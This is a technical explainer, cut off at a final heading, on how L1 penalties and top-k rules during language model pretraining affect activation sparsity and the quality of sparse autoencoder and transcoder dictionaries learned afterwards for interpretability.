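# Activation sparsity penalties in language model pretraining and their effect on dictionary quality

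## What are activation sparsity and dictionary learning?

Activation sparsity is the share of a neural network's internal units that are exactly zero on a given input. Dictionary learning is a family of methods for rewriting a network's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, each taken from a long list (the dictionary) that the method learns from examples. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, use dictionary learning on language models because most of the models' own units are hard to interpret. Developers can also train a model to have sparser activations, hoping that its units, or a dictionary learned from it later, will be easier to interpret.

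### The MLP and its neurons

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it carries a vector from layer to layer, called the residual stream. A layer has two components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates in essentially this form:

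$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it.

The MLP expands its input to a wider hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original width. In the plain version, for an input $x$,

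$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}h + b_{\text{out}}$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$. Its row of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that it adds to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it is active.

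Most recent models use a gated version instead, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several forms:

$$h = g(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and $g$ is an activation function. This design has three matrices where the plain MLP has two, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer to two thirds of its width to keep the number of parameters the same. What counts as a neuron here is a convention. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses the product of the gate value and the "up" value, which is the natural counterpart of $h$ in the plain MLP. The product can be negative because the up value can have either sign.

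The choice of $g$ determines whether neurons ever turn off completely. With ReLU, every negative gate input gives a gate value of exactly zero, so the product with the up value is also zero. GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that replaced ReLU in most models, are never exactly zero for a negative input. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and SiLU is $z/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=-1$, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. At $z=-5$, GELU's magnitude is roughly a millionth, while SiLU still gives about −0.03.

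*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) points out that models with activation functions such as SiLU have no strictly zero activations. It uses a looser notion of sparsity, studying how many small values one can discard before performance suffers. If only exact zeros count, a SiLU model has essentially no activation sparsity, however many of its activations are tiny.

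Researchers usually report activation sparsity as L0, the average number of nonzero units per token. A layer of 1,000 neurons with an L0 of 50 has an average activation sparsity of 95%, and the set of active neurons changes from token to token. Weight sparsity instead sets some of the model's connections to zero for every input. In mixture-of-experts routing, a router picks a few large blocks of neurons for each token, and all the neurons inside a chosen block may be active.

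### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the sentence is about food", but the term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions and treats a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It also assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, so that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

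It would be convenient if each of those directions were a single neuron. There is some reason to expect it in an MLP, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately and so makes the coordinates special. The residual stream has no such preferred axes: one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, and have the same model. (This is why "neuron" is the wrong word for a coordinate of the residual stream.)

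Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The features then cannot each have their own neuron.

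A small example shows how this can work at all. Take a space of two dimensions and three features, and give the features these directions, which point outwards from the centre at 120 degrees to each other:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU. This is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with the bias set to zero. If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). The dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reading is exactly right. The reading is also exact when only B or only C is present.

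If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). The dot products are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the reading gives the correct two features at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel, so the vector is (0, 0) and the reading gives no features.

Superposition works only when features are sparse enough that they rarely coincide. If three features are each present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 tokens in 10,000. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide on half of all tokens, which makes superposition useless.

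The first coordinate is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when either B or C is. The second is 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Neither coordinate on its own corresponds to a single feature, although the three features have distinct directions.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Suppose that someone has only the two-dimensional activation vectors, collected over many tokens, and wants to recover the three directions. This is the problem that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses. An SAE is a small network that turns an activation vector into a longer list of mostly zero coefficients and then rebuilds the vector from that list. In the standard version, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues both used with small variations, an activation vector $a$ goes through two steps:

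$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. The list $f$ gives how much of each direction goes into the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation vectors have dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors.

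Training minimizes

$$\|a-\hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, where $\lambda$ is a constant that the experimenter sets. Penalizing L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, would be more direct, but L0 gives no gradient to train on.

The toy example shows why the penalty favours the right directions. Feature B produces the vector (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains B's own direction rebuilds this vector with one coefficient of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 1. A dictionary of the horizontal and vertical axes (in both signs) can rebuild it just as exactly, but with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.87, giving a penalty of 1.37.

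An SAE could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by making all the coefficients smaller and the directions longer, so experimenters usually fix the directions at length 1. The penalty still makes the coefficients too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this shrinkage and illustrate it with a single feature of strength 1. Minimizing $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ over the coefficient $f$ gives $f = 1-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda=1$ the SAE reconstructs only half of the true value, even though $f=1$ would reconstruct it perfectly. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and use a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

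A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE but a different target. The SAE receives an activation vector and must rebuild that same vector. The transcoder receives the input of an MLP and must predict the MLP's output. With $\text{TC}(x)$ for the transcoder's output and $z$ for its list of coefficients, Dunefsky and colleagues train it on

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

While an SAE trained on the MLP's output describes only that output, a transcoder must also capture how the output depends on the input. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace a computation through it.

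### How researchers score a dictionary

A dictionary should be accurate while using few entries. Nearly every evaluation therefore reports L0, which here is the average number of dictionary entries active per token. A common measure of accuracy is normalized mean squared error (NMSE), the average squared error divided by the variance of the target. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski, among others, report it as the fraction of variance unexplained.

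NMSE treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they matter to the model's predictions. Loss recovered is a check on that. The experimenter runs the language model with the dictionary's reconstruction spliced in where the original activations were, and measures the next-token prediction loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the score as

$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}$$

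where "loss with zeros" comes from a run in which a vector of zeros replaces the activations. If the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros 5.0 and the loss with the reconstruction 3.1, the dictionary recovers 95%.

The percentage of loss recovered can mislead when comparing dictionaries from two different language models, as any test of sparse training must. A dictionary that raises the loss by 0.1 scores 95% in a model where zeroing the layer raises the loss by 2.0, but only 80% in one where zeroing it raises the loss by 0.5. Dunefsky and colleagues use the plain difference in loss, which avoids this problem.

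None of these figures measures whether a person could understand the entries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a dictionary of unlimited size with an entry for each possible vector. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry per token, but it would explain nothing. Researchers therefore also use automated interpretability (AutoInterp) scores. A language model is given passages where a unit is active and writes a short description of the unit. The same model or another then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the unit, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

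Readers can compare AutoInterp scores within a paper but seldom across papers, because papers compute them differently. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses ten passages where the unit is active and ten where it is inactive, so guessing gives 0.5. SAEBench uses four passages chosen because they activate the unit and ten random ones, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71 on a rarely active unit. Cunningham and colleagues used an older score, the correlation between predicted and actual activations, for which chance is 0.

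AutoInterp also works on any unit that switches on and off, whether a neuron in the model or an entry in a dictionary. A high score for a model's neurons therefore does not measure how good a dictionary trained on that model would be.

### Two penalties with the same name

The L1 penalty in an SAE's loss applies to the dictionary's coefficients. It acts after the language model has finished training, and the model's weights stay fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same setup for transcoders, which are trained while the language model is frozen.

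A developer can also put an L1 penalty in the language model's own training loss. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, train on

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda_{\text{model}} \cdot \text{average of } |h|$$

where the average runs over all neurons, tokens and layers. This penalty changes the model's weights, and with them the activations that any later dictionary has to explain. Raising $\lambda$ in an SAE gives a sparser description of the same model. Raising $\lambda_{\text{model}}$ gives a different model, which may predict text less well.

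The top-k rule can cause the same confusion. In an SAE, it limits how many dictionary entries are active. Korznikov and colleagues instead build it into the language model's MLP, and *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models in which a top-k function replaces the activation function in chosen layers. In both of those cases, the rule shapes the language model from the first step of training.

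Bricken and colleagues list three ways to find features that superposition hides: train a model without superposition, perhaps by encouraging sparse activations; learn a dictionary from an ordinary model; or combine the two. In the combined approach, sparsity pressure during training might make a later SAE or transcoder more accurate at the same L0, or make its entries easier to interpret. It might also raise the prediction loss, or require a wider model that uses more compute to bring the loss back down. Models trained with and without sparsity pressure should therefore be compared at equal prediction loss (loss-matched), because a model that has learned less may be easier to decompose for that reason alone.

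## How do L1 penalties and top-k rules act during training?

An L1 penalty makes a language model's activations sparse by changing its training loss, whereas a top-k rule changes the network itself and leaves the loss unchanged.

### How an L1 penalty turns neurons off

Gradient descent works out how the loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Take one ReLU neuron on one token, with input $z$ and activation $h=\text{ReLU}(z)$, and add a penalty $\lambda|h|$ to the prediction loss. The gradient of the total with respect to $z$ is

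$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial(\text{prediction loss})}{\partial h}+\lambda & \text{if } z>0\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } z<0\end{cases}$$

An L1 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the gradient for a positive activation, whether the activation is 5 or 0.005. A weak activation therefore stays above zero only if the gradient of the prediction loss opposes the penalty with at least equal strength. A squared penalty $\lambda h^2$ would instead add $2\lambda h$, which shrinks as $h$ approaches zero, so weak activations would get weaker without ever reaching zero.

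To see what this does to useful activations, suppose that the prediction loss near its minimum looks like $(h-h^*)^2$, where $h^*$ is the best activation for predicting the next token. With the penalty added, the minimum moves to

$$h=\max(0,\;h^*-\lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, an activation that should be 0.05 becomes 0 and one that should be 1 becomes 0.9. The same subtraction causes both changes, so the penalty can't produce zeros without also shrinking the activations that remain. SAEs have the same problem. An MLP can compensate more than an SAE because its output weights can grow, but this only partly corrects the shrinkage. For example, activations of 1 and 0.2 become 0.9 and 0.1. Scaling them up until the first is 1 again leaves the second at 0.11, about half of what it should be.

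(The calculation is idealized, because it treats each activation as free to move by itself. The optimizer can only change the neuron's weights, which affect its activation on every token.)

The penalty needs ReLU, or a similar function, to give exact zeros. SiLU is zero only at $z=0$. For negative inputs, its magnitude peaks at about 0.28 near $z=-1.28$ and then fades without reaching zero. An L1 penalty therefore pushes inputs above −1.28 towards zero and inputs below −1.28 further down, which leaves many small values and almost no exact zeros. *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, Meta, 2026) reports that an L1 penalty on a SiLU model gave little sparsity and worse predictions. The paper's method first replaces SiLU with R-S+, a function that equals SiLU for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Starting the penalty early, while the model still had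 SiLU, didn't help. At a coefficient of 0.03, one small model ended at 74% sparsity with the early start and 81% without it.

ReLU has zero gradient when a neuron is off, so a token that doesn't activate the neuron contributes nothing to its weight updates. A neuron that is off on every token gets no gradient and stays dead unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. An L1 penalty makes dead neurons more common because it only pushes activations down.

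Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, counted a neuron as dead if it stayed off for a whole training step of about a million tokens. With the coefficient they recommend, $2\times10^{-5}$, more than 30% of neurons were dead, and most of the deaths came within roughly the first 1,000 steps. They tried two remedies:

- **Delaying the penalty.** They trained for 5,000 steps without it and then raised the coefficient linearly over another 5,000. Almost no neurons died, but the model ended with 108 active neurons per token on average, compared with 29 under the standard recipe, even though the final coefficient was 15 times larger.
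- **Reinitializing dead neurons.** After every step they found the neurons whose gate was never positive, and replaced their gate weights with a mix of 90% old weights and 10% random noise. This also removed nearly all dead neurons, and the average stayed at 29.

### Two published penalties

Both papers penalize a gated MLP. With $g$ for a neuron's gate value and $u$ for its up value, the penalties for one token in a model with $L$ layers of $H$ neurons each are

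$$\text{Cetin and colleagues:}\quad \frac{\lambda}{LH}\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{neurons}}|g\,u| \qquad\qquad \text{Lomeli and colleagues:}\quad \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{neurons}}|g|$$

The Sakana and NVIDIA formula averages over layers (and over the tokens in a batch), while the Meta formula sums over layers. The same $\lambda$ therefore counts 21 times as much in the Meta formula for a model with 21 layers, like one of Meta's.

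They also penalize different quantities, so their gradients differ. A neuron with a gate value of 0.5 and an up value of −4 contributes 2 to the first sum and 0.5 to the second. If the gate value is 2 and the up value is 1, it contributes 2 to both. Meta's penalty pushes every active gate output towards zero equally. Under the other penalty, the push on a gate is proportional to the size of its up value, so a gate can stay open with almost no penalty if its up value is close to zero.

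An L1 coefficient alone is a poor predictor of sparsity, as the two papers show. Lomeli and colleagues start from 0.001, which for their 21-layer model corresponds to 0.021 in Cetin and colleagues' formula, about a thousand times what Cetin and colleagues recommend. Yet a fixed coefficient of 0.001 gave only 77% sparsity in the 21-layer model, while $2\times10^{-5}$ gave more than 99% in Cetin and colleagues' model. The experiments differ in many ways, including the activation function and whether the penalty applied from the first step of training, and the papers don't isolate which difference matters most.

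The same penalty coefficient can produce different levels of sparsity, even within one paper. When Lomeli and colleagues applied a coefficient of 0.03 to models of different sizes, sparsity was about 10 percentage points higher in a model with 1.84 billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

### The rescaling loophole

There is a more basic problem with L1, which is that a model can lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. ReLU has the property that $\text{ReLU}(z/c)=\text{ReLU}(z)/c$ for any positive $c$. (Mathematicians call such functions homogeneous.) Take a plain MLP, divide its input weights and biases by $c$, and multiply its output weights by $c$:

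$$(c\,W_{\text{out}})\;\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}}{c}\right)=W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})$$

The layer's output is unchanged for every input, so the model's predictions and prediction loss are also unchanged. But all the layer's activations are $c$ times smaller, and so is the L1 penalty.

With $c=10$, a layer's activations on some token change from (3, 0, 0.5, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0.05, 0). The penalty falls from $3.5\lambda$ to $0.35\lambda$, while L0 stays at 2. This rescaling leaves the prediction loss unchanged, so the loss does nothing to prevent it.

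Gated MLPs have the same loophole. If the penalty is on the product $gu$, the model can exploit it only by shrinking the product and enlarging the down projection. If the penalty is on $g$ alone, the model can also shrink the gate and enlarge the up value, which leaves the product unchanged. This trade is only approximate for Meta's R-S+ function, because dividing its input by 10 divides its output by between 10 and about 17, depending on the input.

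Weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls all weights towards zero, limits the loophole. In its textbook form, it adds a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the loss. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) discusses a theorem that if a network minimizes a loss with weight decay, each ReLU neuron's input and output weight vectors have the same length. If the lengths differed, one could rescale the neuron's weights to reduce the sum of squares without changing the network's output.

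An L1 penalty on activations upsets this balance, and we can work out by how much. Suppose that a neuron's input and output weights both have length 1, that its weight-decay term is $\frac{\mu}{2}(1^2+1^2)=\mu$, and that its average L1 penalty is $P$. Rescaling by $c$ changes the sum of the two terms to

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left(\frac{1}{c^2}+c^2\right)+\frac{P}{c}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mu(c^3-1/c)=P$. If the L1 and weight-decay terms start out equal, the best $c$ is about 1.22. The best $c$ reaches 10 only if the L1 term starts out about 1,000 times as large as the weight-decay term. Some rescaling therefore always lowers the combined penalty, but the increase in weight decay soon outweighs the benefit of rescaling further.

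The theorem is a rough guide to real training runs. Cetin and colleagues use AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly at each step instead of adding a term to the loss, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their models. AdamW still shrinks large weights the most, which should limit rescaling in a similar way.

Rescaling activations can lower the L1 term, so a falling L1 term is not evidence that a model is getting sparser. Papers need to report L0, or the share of exact zeros, which rescaling can't change.

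Another response is to replace L1 with a measure that ignores scale. The Hoyer measure divides a vector's L1 norm by its Euclidean length. For (3, 4) this is 7/5 = 1.4, and for (0.3, 0.4) it is 0.7/0.5, also 1.4. For (5, 0) it is 1, the lowest possible value. *DeepHoyer* (2019) notes that L1 has a single minimum at the origin, whereas the Hoyer measure has minima along the axes. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a version of the Hoyer measure for its autoencoders, arguing that ordinary norm penalties cause trivial shrinkage and can produce dead units. This version compares each unit's activations across tokens, so a unit gets a low penalty if it is strongly active on a few tokens and nearly inactive on the rest.

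### Aiming for a target sparsity

Instead of guessing a coefficient, a developer can choose the sparsity and let the coefficient adjust. Lomeli and colleagues do this with a rule from Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, who designed it for mixture-of-experts routers. After training step $i$, the new coefficient is

$$\lambda_{i+1}=\lambda_i\cdot\alpha^{\text{sign}(s^*-s_i)}$$

where $s^*$ is the target sparsity and $s_i$ is the current sparsity, averaged over all the activations. The Meta paper starts at $\lambda=0.001$ with $\alpha=1.03$. If the model is less sparse than the target, the coefficient rises by 3%; if it is sparser, the coefficient falls by about 3%. The rule ignores the size of the gap, so the coefficient rises by the same 3% whether the model is 1 or 50 percentage points short.

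A tenfold rise takes $\ln 10/\ln 1.03\approx 78$ consecutive steps. Wang and colleagues started much lower, at $10^{-8}$, and used a larger factor, 1.2, which gives a tenfold rise in about 13 steps. Their routers went from dense to sparse within roughly the first 100 steps of training.

The adaptive rule also makes the rescaling loophole much less useful. If the model shrinks its activations without producing more zeros, sparsity stays below the target and the coefficient keeps rising until zeros appear. Wang and colleagues observed that after their routers reached the target, the L1 term slowly fell and the coefficient slowly rose, while their product and the sparsity stayed about the same. Rescaling would produce this pattern, although they didn't check whether it was the cause. They warn that a fixed coefficient would be unsafe for their routers, because the outputs can shrink towards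 zero without limit.

### How a top-k rule trains

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0 on some token, and $k=2$. The top-k rule keeps 2.0 and 1.5 and sets 0.9 to 0.

The backward pass treats the selection as fixed. The first two neurons receive the ordinary gradient of the prediction loss, with no added term pushing them towards zero. The third receives no gradient from this token, even though its activation was positive and might have been useful. It can improve only through tokens on which it ranks in the top two, or through changes elsewhere in the network.

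Top-k selection can also make the output jump after a tiny weight update. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two experts have scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and a top-1 rule keeps the first. If an update changes the scores to 0.49 and 0.51, the output changes from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). With ReLU, a unit turns on or off only when its value is close to zero, so the output changes smoothly.

A top-k rule ranks neurons by activation, and dividing every activation in the layer by 10 doesn't affect the ranking, so the L1 loophole has no counterpart here. But rescaling a single neuron can change its rank. A neuron with an activation of 0.9 and an output vector of length 3 would add a vector of length 2.7 to the residual stream, yet it ranks below a neuron with an activation of 1.5 and an output vector of length 1. In an ordinary ReLU layer, one could rescale either neuron without changing the layer's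 output, but with a top-k rule, the size of a neuron's input weights helps determine how often it is active.

Since neurons outside the top k get no gradient, a strict rule at the start of training would fix many of them in their random initial state. *TopK Language Models* deals with this by annealing, which means introducing the rule gradually. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector without the rule and $T(x)$ is the same vector with everything outside the top k set to zero, the layer uses

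$$y=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)T(x)$$

Units in the top k always keep their full value, and the others keep a fraction $\alpha$ of theirs. This fraction falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training (4,000 of 20,000 steps). At step 2,000, units outside the top k contribute half their value and receive half the gradient they otherwise would. The rule adds no zeros to the layer until $\alpha$ reaches 0.

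Korznikov and colleagues borrow resampling from SAE training. Every 1,000 steps, they randomly reinitialize any neuron that is active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and $k=8$, so the average neuron is active on about 1 token in 1,000, roughly 200 times the threshold. At the end of training, 3.5% of its neurons were dead. With twice as many neurons and the same $k$, 22.9% were dead despite the resampling, and raising $k$ to 16 lowered this to 15.7%. Competition for the $k$ active places can therefore kill neurons much as an L1 penalty does.

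### Fixed and variable numbers of active neurons

With a top-k rule, the developer sets L0 directly. (If ReLU comes first, as in the models of Korznikov and colleagues, $k$ is an upper limit, because a token may have fewer than $k$ positive activations.) With a fixed L1 coefficient, the developer learns L0 only by training the model, and the adaptive version controls only the average L0. Top-k also avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes, because it leaves the activations it keeps unchanged.

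Under an L1 penalty, on the other hand, the number of active neurons varies widely between tokens. In the sparse model of Cetin and colleagues, a token activates about 29 neurons per layer on average, but the maximum in a layer is often more than ten times that layer's average. Fragments of web links such as "doi" and "nlm", which usually come before predictable text, activate the fewest neurons. Words like "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate many, and so do the first few tokens of a passage, where the model has little context. When the penalty was so strong that less than one neuron was active on average, a few tokens still activated several hundred.

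A top-k rule allows the same number of active neurons, $k$, on "doi" and "formaldehyde". If $k$ is large enough for "formaldehyde", it will probably let through weak activations on "doi" that contribute little, and if it suits "doi", it may cut off useful activations on "formaldehyde". Someone interpreting the neurons might prefer a fixed limit, because it guarantees that no token needs more than $k$ neurons to explain it, or a variable number, because it may be closer to how much the model is computing.

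### MLP neurons or the residual stream

Korznikov and colleagues apply the top-k rule inside the MLP, after ReLU. A neuron outside the top k adds nothing to the residual stream on that token, and whatever earlier layers added there remains intact. The residual stream stays dense, and each neuron's output vector can point in any direction within it.

The models in *TopK Language Models* apply the rule to the residual stream after each layer except the last two, keeping 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions. This is a tighter restriction, because a dimension outside the top 64 loses everything that earlier layers stored in it. To compensate, the models have a wider residual stream, with MLPs of the usual width, and keep the last two layers dense.

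The placement of the penalty or rule also affects which directions training favours. A top-k rule on the residual stream breaks the stream's usual rotational symmetry. For example, if a feature lies along the first of two dimensions, with the vector (1, 0), a rule that keeps only the largest coordinate leaves it unchanged. If the vector is rotated by 30 degrees, it becomes (0.87, 0.5), and the rule keeps (0.87, 0), losing a quarter of the squared length. Training therefore favours features that lie along one or a few residual dimensions. An L1 penalty on the residual stream would have a similar effect, since the same rotation raises the vector's L1 norm from 1 to 1.37.

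MLP neurons already have a special status as individual dimensions, because ReLU acts on each of them separately. Sparsity pressure on them changes how many are active on a token. On the residual stream, it also gives individual dimensions this status, which they would otherwise lack. For example, *TopK Language Models* describes a concept, "work", that stays on the same residual dimension from layer to layer.

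## Why might sparse training help a later dictionary, and why might it not?

There are two main reasons to expect sparsity pressure during training to help a dictionary learned afterwards. A small amount of pressure should barely increase prediction loss, and a sum of a few vectors is easier to decompose than a sum of many. Most objections arise because an L1 penalty or top-k rule limits how many neurons are active, while a dictionary is meant to find features.

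### A small reduction in superposition should be nearly free

Elhage and colleagues make the first argument in a footnote. Training should settle on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss. If $s$ is the amount of superposition and $s_0$ is the amount at the minimum, the loss nearby is approximately

$$L(s)\approx L(s_0)+\frac{c}{2}(s-s_0)^2$$

The slope of the loss at a minimum is zero, so a small reduction in superposition raises the loss very little, and the increase is approximately proportional to the square of the reduction. If reducing superposition by 10% raised the loss by 0.001, reducing it by 50% would raise the loss by about 0.025, assuming the approximation still held. Elhage and colleagues conclude that an L1 penalty should be able to reduce superposition at least a little with essentially no effect on performance.

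How small the reduction has to be depends on the curvature $c$, which can't be determined from this argument, and a reduction small enough to leave prediction loss almost unchanged may also be too small to help a dictionary. In the earlier example, a penalty of $\lambda=0.2$ removed an activation of 0.05 but also lowered one of 1 to 0.9, which raised prediction loss by 0.01. With $\lambda=0.02$, that increase is only 0.0001, but the weak activation falls only to 0.04, so its neuron is still active.

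Developers also usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, so the slope may not be exactly zero. In the toy models, features switch abruptly between having their own dimension, sharing one and being absent, so a penalty may not lower superposition smoothly. Elhage and colleagues expect that removing superposition completely would require a much larger model, because language models store information about people who probably appear on fewer than one token in a million, and every feature that rare would need its own neuron.

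An experimenter could test the argument by training the same model with a series of L1 coefficients, starting from zero. The prediction loss should stay nearly flat at first and then curve upwards. The experimenter would then check whether a dictionary's error at a fixed L0 starts to fall while the loss is still flat. If it falls only once the loss is clearly rising, coefficients small enough to keep the loss flat don't help interpretability.

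### A sum of few vectors is easier to take apart

With ReLU and a strong L1 penalty, or with a top-k rule, only a few neurons contribute to an MLP's output on each token. Sparse training therefore guarantees that the MLP's output has a sparse description, which is what an SAE is trained to find.

Whether an SAE can find that description is a separate question. Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of it, in which the list of vectors is known and one only has to work out which of them are in the sum. Suppose that there are $n$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $m$, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. If a vector is a combination of $k$ of them and

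$$k<\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other combination of $k$ or fewer gives the same vector. One can also find the combination by choosing, among all the exact descriptions, the one with the smallest L1 norm.

Donoho and Huo proved an early result of this kind for lists made of two orthonormal bases, and Elad and Bruckstein (2002) improved it in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*. The result for general lists comes from *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003). *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a condition under which a greedy method, which picks one vector at a time, also succeeds.

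The threshold comes from a simple calculation. If all $k$ vectors in the sum have strength 1, we can take the dot product of the sum with each vector on the list. For a vector in the sum, the result is at least $1-(k-1)\mu$, because each of the other $k-1$ vectors can subtract at most $\mu$. For a vector not in the sum, the result is at most $k\mu$ in size. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when $k$ is below the threshold, which guarantees that the vectors in the sum have the largest dot products.

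For the three directions at 120 degrees, $\mu=0.5$ and the threshold is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only one feature at a time. It can't cover two because A plus B is (0.5, 0.87), which equals −1 times C, so C alone is the sparser description if negative coefficients are allowed.

### 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions

Now take a layer of 8,192 neurons that writes to a residual stream with 256 dimensions. The Welch bound limits how far apart the neurons' output vectors can be:

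$$\mu\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{7936}{256\times 8191}}\approx 0.062$$

With $\mu$ at this minimum, the threshold is about 8.6, so the guarantee covers at most $k=8$ active neurons. It will be weaker for real weights, because $\mu$ reaches the minimum only when the vectors are spread out perfectly evenly. Even with random directions, the largest cosine among the roughly 33.6 million pairs of vectors would typically be about 0.34. That lowers the threshold to just under 2, so the guarantee covers only one active neuron.

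Recovery can still succeed with two or more active neurons, because the guarantee is a worst-case bound. A single unusually close pair of vectors determines $\mu$ for the whole list, and the bound also assumes that all the overlaps push in the wrong direction at once. With eight active neurons and overlaps of 0.062, an inactive vector could get a reading of 0.5 if all the overlaps had the same sign. If the signs were random, a typical reading would be about 0.17, which is easy to tell apart from 1.

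In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that when there are many more vectors than dimensions, guarantees based on $\mu$ hold only for $k$ up to roughly $\sqrt{m}$. Stronger conditions, which suitable random vectors meet, guarantee recovery when $m$ is proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. Doubling the number of active vectors then requires about twice as many dimensions, rather than four times as many.

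SAEs have a harder task than these theorems describe. In the theorems, an optimizer searches for the best coefficients for each vector separately, whereas an SAE computes them all with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Shi and colleagues report that if a single linear map has to read back every combination of $k$ features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as $k^2$. Adding a ReLU can help, but how much depends on the inputs. Activations also contain parts that no dictionary describes exactly. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) note that noise generally makes the search for a sparse description unstable, but show that it can be stable if the description is sparse enough and the dictionary's vectors are suitably arranged. Both problems get easier as $k$ falls, which is a point in favour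 of sparse training.

### Learning the vectors as well

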